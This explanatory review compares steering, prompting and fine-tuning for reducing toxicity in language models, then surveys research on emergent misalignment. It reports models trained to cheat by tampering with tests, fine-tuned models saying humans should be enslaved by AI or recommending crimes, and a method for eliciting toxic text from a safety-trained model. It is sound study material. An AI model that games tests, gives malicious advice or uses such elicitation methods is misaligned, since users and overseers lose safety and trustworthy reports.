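The average covers every dataset outside the area the researchers were trying to change. If the scores on three such datasets change by 0, +3 and −6 percentage points, the entanglement is √((0 + 9 + 36) / 3), or about 3.9 points. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out, so an unplanned improvement also counts as entanglement.

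Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviour, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, changed much more, deteriorating by 76% in the worst case. Steering the models away from inventing facts moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

These results weaken a common safeguard in detoxification studies. Several of the steering methods described earlier were required to preserve a model's MMLU score, but Siu and colleagues found that reasoning is the area least likely to reveal unintended changes. A model could therefore keep its MMLU score while becoming more flattering or shifting politically.

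Steering only when a condition is met usually reduced the side effects but didn't eliminate them. In one experiment, conditional steering meant to make Llama more faithful to its source text also made it answer harmful requests and agree more often with hateful statements. A developer who steers a model for accuracy would therefore have to retest it for hateful output.

SteeringSafety does not directly measure toxic writing. It tests whether the model agrees or disagrees with ToxiGen statements and does not score text that the model generates. Steering against bias improved the results by less than 20%, possibly because the models already did well. These figures can't be compared with the ToxiGen scores in the 4chan experiment, which rated the models' own continuations.

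### Steering a safety-trained model towards toxicity

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, compared steering with prompting on a practical task, writing summaries. They had 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, summarise messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers, usually 250 texts from each collection. For each property they wanted to control, including sentiment and toxicity, they computed a difference of averages from 100 pairs of texts.

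Steering changed sentiment easily. On Llama 1B, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism and 0.79 with strong steering. But strong steering also made models add cheerful events that were not in the article. Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries, and on larger models it controlled the text about as well as steering.

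Toxicity was much harder to induce. Moderate steering had almost no effect, and at high strengths the models mostly repeated toxic words instead of writing an abusive summary. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is plausible, but a neutral article about government debt also gives a model little to be abusive about. Steering the same models before their safety training would help distinguish between the two explanations.

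When the researchers combined moderate steering with a prompt that encouraged toxicity, Llama 3B wrote toxic text without a complete breakdown in quality. Neither method had achieved this alone. Safety training that resists one method may therefore fail against a combination of methods.

Braun and colleagues couldn't measure whether steering reduces toxicity, because the ordinary summaries contained almost none. Many everyday uses of a chatbot also produce almost no toxic text. Steering can do little good on average in these uses, while any reduction in text quality affects every reply.

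### Combining steering with fine-tuning or prompting

Developers can also combine methods. *CausalDetox* applies both steering and fine-tuning to a small set of attention heads. To choose the heads, the researchers estimate how likely it is that a given head makes a text toxic and that the text would not be toxic if the head behaved differently. They then train those heads to concentrate the model's information about toxicity, so that steering can target it more precisely. The 4chan experiment had a similar aim, to make toxicity easier to separate from everything else.

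The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on prompts based on ToxiGen and scored the output with Detoxify. The untreated model scored 0.250.

| Number of heads | Fine-tuning only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.220 | 0.238 | 0.201 |
| 36 | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.169 |

The paper's text compares the 0.220 from fine-tuning 18 heads with the 0.169 from fine-tuning and steering 36, so the difference reflects both the added steering and the larger number of heads. Adding steering to fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.019 with 18 heads and by 0.062 with 36, though steering alone had already reached 0.183 with 36 heads. Fine-tuning alone achieved most of the combined reduction with 18 heads but only about a quarter of it with 36, so the paper's suggestion that fine-tuning provides most of the benefit does not hold for 36 heads.

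The combination gave the lowest toxicity in both rows, and with 36 heads its perplexity was almost the same as the untreated model's. But the judge model rated its fluency lower, at 1.40 out of 2 compared with 1.74 for steering alone. This form of fine-tuning also differs from DPO, so the results don't show what steering would add after DPO.

Two human raters confirmed that the steering had some effect. They gave the untreated model's texts an average toxicity of 0.240, where 1 means toxic, and the steered model's texts 0.184. On 60 texts, that is a difference of only about three toxic texts.

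Steering also combined well with prompting in the summarisation study. Braun and colleagues needed a steering strength of about 1.5 to shift average sentiment by about half a point on Gemma 12B, but only 0.5 when they added a suitable prompt. Weaker steering does less damage to the text. It is unclear whether the same combination works for removing toxicity, because the study had too little toxicity to remove.

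### A strong prompt against toxicity

*Right Token, Right Time* compares steering with a carefully chosen prompt for reducing toxicity. It uses RealToxicityPrompts and the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering methods may alter only a limited share of tokens, called the budget.

The simpler method steers the tokens whose activations look least like non-toxic text. The other, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. Its chance of steering a token is

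p = p₀ + 1.0 × e + 0.2 × ē

where p₀ is a constant that keeps the method within its budget, e is how far the current token falls short of a target, and ē is a running average of recent shortfalls. The software limits p to values between 0 and 1. If the text has been on target and one token falls short by 0.5, ē is 0.1 and the chance of steering rises by 0.52. If the text has fallen short by 0.5 for a long time, ē is 0.5 and the chance rises by 0.6. The method therefore spends slightly more of its budget on a passage that stays hostile than on a single harsh word.

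Both methods reduced toxicity more than the prompt did, except when the budget was very small. The researchers also tested whether steering Gemma against toxicity made its answers to everyday requests worse. Two judge models compared each answer with the untreated model's, and a rate above 50% means the judge preferred the treated version more often.

| Method | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Perplexity |
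|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | – | – | 23.0 |
| Prompting | 42.4% | 46.3% | 23.5 |
| Steering every token | 43.2% | 44.9% | 41.2 |
| CLABS, half of tokens | 56.2% | 55.6% | 23.9 |

This is the best evidence here that selective steering can beat a good prompt at reducing toxicity, but it comes from base models, which treat an instruction as more text to continue. The same prompt would probably work better on a chat model, just as a request for respectful text worked better on InstructGPT than on GPT-3. SteerScope used chat models and found prompting more effective, so the kind of model may explain much of the disagreement.

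### Practical differences

The best method also depends on what a developer can access and afford.

| | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text input only | The model's activations | The weights, or a fine-tuning service |
| Data | None required | A pair of words to many thousands of examples | Dozens to tens of thousands of examples |
| Training | None | None for simple methods | Always |
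| Running cost | Extra tokens to process | Usually very small | Usually none |
| To undo it | Delete the prompt | Set the strength to zero | Restore the old weights |
| To adjust it | Reword the prompt | Change one number | Usually retrain |

Most customers of a commercial chatbot can only send it text, so prompting may be their only option. Prompting adds computation to each request, because the model must process the instructions as well as the user's message. The prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* averaged 93 tokens. Adding 93 tokens to a 31-token question makes the input four times as long.

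Simple steering adds one list of numbers to another, which takes very little computing. The checks in *Right Token, Right Time* add about a millionth of the computing needed to generate a token. More elaborate methods can be slower. One version of CausalDetox searches a collection of examples for those most similar to each input, and its developers warn that the delay could rule it out for busy services.

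Fine-tuning with LoRA adds no computing at run time once a developer has merged the added weights into the model. Wu, Yu and colleagues note that merging is impractical for a company that runs many versions of a model for different customers. Switching between separate sets of added weights then takes extra computing. A steering vector is much smaller, so it is easier to swap between customers.

The amount of data needed varies within each category. In SteerScope, difference of averages achieved much of its full effect with a few examples, while LoRA and A-PSR needed more. But the full effect of difference of averages was small, so needing little data is a limited advantage.

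The clearest practical benefit of steering is that developers can adjust its strength, though the useful range can be narrow. When CausalDetox steered 72 heads of Llama 3 8B on another set of prompts, doubling the strength cut toxicity from 0.323 to 0.011, but it also raised perplexity from 14.0 to 29.9 and lowered fluency from 1.28 to 0.45 out of 2.

Adversarial users are a bigger problem for prompting than for steering. A user can write text that contradicts a system prompt, but can't switch off a change that the developer makes to the activations. This probably explains why RePS withstood attacks that defeated prompts. Steered models are still vulnerable, since a user's text also affects the activations. Such attacks can also succeed against fine-tuned models.

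Long conversations are largely untested. AxBench stopped answers at 128 tokens, and the longest summaries in Braun and colleagues' study had 300. A small distortion that is harmless in one reply might build up over fifty, because each reply becomes part of the text the model continues. A system prompt might also lose influence as the conversation grows. Neither study can show which problem is worse.

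### Whether deployed chatbots use steering

It is unclear whether any deployed chatbot relies on steering to avoid toxic text. The methods described earlier for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models are forms of training, but those descriptions are incomplete, so the companies could also be using steering.

It is technically possible to offer a steered chatbot to the public. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude that it had steered to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer. The release demonstrated research on Claude's internal features and was not a safety measure.

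## Narrow fine-tuning that makes a model toxic

Fine-tuning can also make a polite model hostile, even when the training examples contain no rude words. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to write code with security flaws, and the models began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or intentions. Not all of the misaligned answers are toxic, since some recommend a crime in polite language.

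### The insecure-code experiment

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with a vulnerability and didn't warn the user, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. When a researcher asked a fine-tuned model for three philosophical thoughts, it answered that humans "should be enslaved by AI", as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports.

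*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that models did not become hostile when trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to make a model hostile. It seems to matter that the assistant gives the code to someone who doesn't know about the flaws.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, and this figure is a better guide to how the model usually behaved.

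Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of their tests. The largest increase was 23 percentage points, on deception. They also had models complete neutral sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life.

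### How OpenAI compared the model before and after

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that many kinds of bad advice have the same effect as bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any subject made GPT-4o misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

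A judge model graded the answers to 44 test questions. It counted answers as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The score therefore includes explicit racism and fantasies of violence, but it measures misalignment rather than toxicity.

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that breaks activations down into features. They trained it on the base model's activations, expecting that the relevant features had formed during pre-training. The comparison had five steps:

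1. Run the test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and record the average activity of each of 2.1 million features.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, find the greatest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten features that then have the strongest effect.
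5. Read the texts that activate those ten features most.

The most effective feature had ranked tenth in the second step. In web text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a German airman in the Second World War who jokes about firing on a crowd, or a villain in fan fiction. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks that tell the assistant to play a character without scruples. It distinguished these from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature because it seems to represent a type of character rather than particular words. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

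### Raising and lowering the toxic persona feature

When the researchers raised the feature in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comic-book villain, asking for "unlimited control over the lives of all people" when offered a single wish. Lowering the feature in the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code but was less effective on the one trained on bad legal advice. Raising the feature enough to cause misalignment also made some answers incoherent or cut them short, and OpenAI calls steering a "blunt instrument".

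These experiments are causal evidence, because the researchers changed only the feature and the behaviour changed with it. The feature's rise after fine-tuning is only a correlation. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had selected the feature partly for rising in nine of those same models.

Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice would strengthen a villainous persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the feature made it better at predicting the training answers in every set of incorrect advice, and worse in almost every set of correct advice. During pre-training, GPT-4o had presumably learned to imitate characters who give harmful advice. Strengthening that ability quickly reduces the training loss, but such characters also threaten people and break the law. *Emergent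 Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with evidence that a model can learn to misbehave in the narrow task alone, but learning to misbehave generally is more stable and efficient.

None of this proves that fine-tuning works mainly through such features. Stopping the model from using them during training is a stronger test. Schreiber and Goldstein describe another team's experiment that did this and reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models.

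In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated OpenAI's approach on four open models. By steering single features, they made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

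Another explanation is that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training, as ordinary fine-tuning sometimes does. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, which gives this explanation some support. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version.

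### Reversing the change

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 training steps (30 in OpenAI's own summary), only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. The paper gives the number of corrective examples as 120 in one place and 200 in a summary table, but both are less than 4% of the number used in the original training.

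The repair was less complete than the misalignment score suggests. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviour had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code, and its toxic persona feature remained somewhat raised. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which treated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved again when a prompt contained certain cues.

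Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether quick repair is real. They repeatedly misaligned and realigned models and reproduced emergent misalignment, but the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for the length of the training answers. A model may appear to recover partly because it has learned to write longer or shorter replies. OpenAI's result may not have this problem, but it needs to be replicated with answers of equal length.

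Developers may be able to prevent the damage by stopping training earlier. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, seven training runs on open models produced emergent misalignment. In five of them, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any misalignment was detectable. They counted a stopping point as safe if the model showed no statistically significant difference from one trained on secure code, so they could have missed a small effect. They couldn't stop GPT-4o's training midway, but training it at 3% of the usual learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

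### Persona vectors and steering during training

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, introduced a simpler way to find the direction for a trait. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, summarise the procedure. A researcher gives the model a system prompt telling it to be evil, then one telling it to be kind, and compares the activations:

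persona vector = (average activations with the evil prompt) − (average activations with the kind prompt)

Ordinary steering subtracts this vector while the model writes. Chen and colleagues also added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards, a method they call preventative steering. A model steered towards evil during training, for example, ends up less evil once the steering is removed than it would have been if trained without it.

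A simplified calculation shows why. Let p be how far the model's own activations lie along the trait direction, c the amount that the researchers add, and t the position that best fits the training data. Training then reduces

loss = (p + c − t)²

Suppose p starts at 0 and the bad training data fit best at t = 3. Without steering, training moves p to 3, and the model acquires the trait. If the researchers add c = 3, the loss is already 0, so training leaves p at 0, and the model is back at 0 once they remove the steering. With c = 2, training moves p to 1. Training changes the weights less because the steering already supplies some or all of the trait that helps the model fit the data. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that raising the toxic persona feature lowers the loss on bad advice.

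A developer can also bring the total to 0 by steering after training, which subtracts 3 from a model that has learned to be at 3. But the developer then has to alter the activations in every reply, including harmless ones, and this has the same side effects as other forms of steering.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two approaches directly. They taught a Qwen model with seven billion weights 1,000 facts about events that happened after its original training. Learning new facts can make a model more likely to hallucinate, or make things up, so they used a vector for hallucination. For each approach, they chose a strength that returned the model's hallucination score to about 20 out of 100, its level before fine-tuning.

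| Model | New facts answered correctly | Effect of steering on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | About 6% | – |
| Fine-tuned without steering | 93% | – |
| Steered during fine-tuning | 79% | Accuracy preserved |
| Steered after fine-tuning | 37% | Substantial loss |

Steering during training was clearly better here, although it still lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 percentage points. When Chen and Arditi used it with harmless medical data, the model's existing tendencies to flatter users and invent facts fell almost to zero. This also follows from the calculation above, because adding more of the trait than fitting the data requires pushes p below its starting point.

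Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, obtained weaker results with three models. Training on data that encouraged either flattery or hallucination raised the score for the trait to between 89% and 100%. Even the strongest preventative steering left flattery at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%. They steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. This may explain much of the difference, because a model that can't usefully learn a trait at one layer may still learn it at another.

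Tang and colleagues also found large side effects on safety. Adding the hallucination vector during training made all three models much less likely to comply with harmful requests, with the smaller Qwen model's rate falling from 72% to 4%. Most of this drop probably offset damage from the training data, which had made the models far more compliant. Steering against flattery had small and inconsistent effects, including a rise in Llama's compliance from 8% to 12%. For any one model and trait, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths, so that test would not have revealed these changes.

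Neither comparison measured toxic output such as insults or threats. The method should also work for toxic output if training on bad data strengthens a toxic direction.

### Whether the model acquires a persona

Li and colleagues dispute that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil personality. Using the original model's activations, they measured how far each test question was from the training examples. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data drew more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told models to be evil in the system prompt, the average correlation with distance was close to zero, so the fine-tuned models behaved differently from models playing an evil character.

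The format of the training data also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average, even though the content was the same. The internal directions also differed between datasets. In an Olmo model, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code.

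When the model trained on medical advice had its own misalignment direction removed, its misalignment rate fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised the rate to 15.3%. This is causal evidence against a single direction that can be removed to reduce misalignment in every misaligned model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) did find shared structure. Three of the five most important attention heads recurred in every fine-tuned model.

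The results from Li and colleagues cast more doubt on the word "persona" than on OpenAI's steering experiments. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features. A feature for villainous speech can contribute to misalignment without controlling all of the model's behavior, and its influence may depend on the question. But a direction found in one misaligned model may not repair another.

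### Larger and newer models

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found a consistent effect in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Both have more than 200 billion weights, and the effect generally increased with size. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published a test of eight open models with up to 70 billion weights and found no clear relationship between size and the effect. The results may differ because the later study used 13 training datasets, several of which were much more harmful than insecure code.

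Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including abusive content. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, then

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

If abusive answers rise from 10% to 40%, the shift is 0.33, because a third of the previously acceptable answers have become abusive. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Abusive content | Deception |
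|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.644 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.311 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.178 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.173 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.162 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.046 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shifts. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, which may have inflated its figures.

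The two newest models, at the bottom of the table, changed least, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that newer models resist the effect. In 48 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, a mechanism other than ordinary attention combines information from different tokens. The fine-tuning method left that mechanism unchanged, so the training may have had less influence on this model. Li and colleagues found emergent misalignment in another 2026 model, Qwen3.5-27B, after training it on insecure code. No published test seems to cover the newest closed models.

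### Toxicity as a warning sign

Emergent misalignment gives developers another reason to take toxic output seriously, besides offence and legal risk. If a model starts insulting people after training on data that contain no insults, it may also have started giving dangerous advice. In OpenAI's steering experiments on GPT-4o, amplifying a feature associated with toxic speech also made the model recommend crimes, which is causal evidence for this link.

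A correlation reported by Domingues and colleagues supports it. A fine-tuned model's misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions accounted for 76% of the variation in abusive content, so models that became abusive had usually become worse in other ways. The rate accounted for only 28% of the variation in deception. Gemma-4-31B hardly became more abusive, yet its shift in deception was 0.425. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at 46% to 70% across the models, so a shift of that size would raise a model that started at 60% only to 77%.

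An absence of toxic output is therefore weak evidence that a model is otherwise well behaved. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained models to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that check the code. The models scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions but were more likely to remove safety checks and to give confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have.

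A model can also be rude without being misaligned. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, produced emergent misalignment by training a model on scatological answers, which suggests that even a crude style can spread into worse behaviour. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a similar experiment with swearing. But the judge models in that experiment gave profane answers lower scores even when told to ignore tone. Some of the correlation between toxicity and misalignment may therefore come from judge models scoring swearing as malice. xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts suggests that toxic replies can also have a temporary cause, such as the prompt, and stop when the developer changes it.

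Monitoring a model's internal features might reveal misalignment earlier than checking its text. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, while misalignment first appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in the GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tasks. Its activity stayed fairly low in models trained on human-written data, and these models rarely became misaligned without also becoming incoherent. The results are promising, but they come from one company's models, and nobody has shown how often the feature would raise a false alarm in a developer's everyday fine-tuning.
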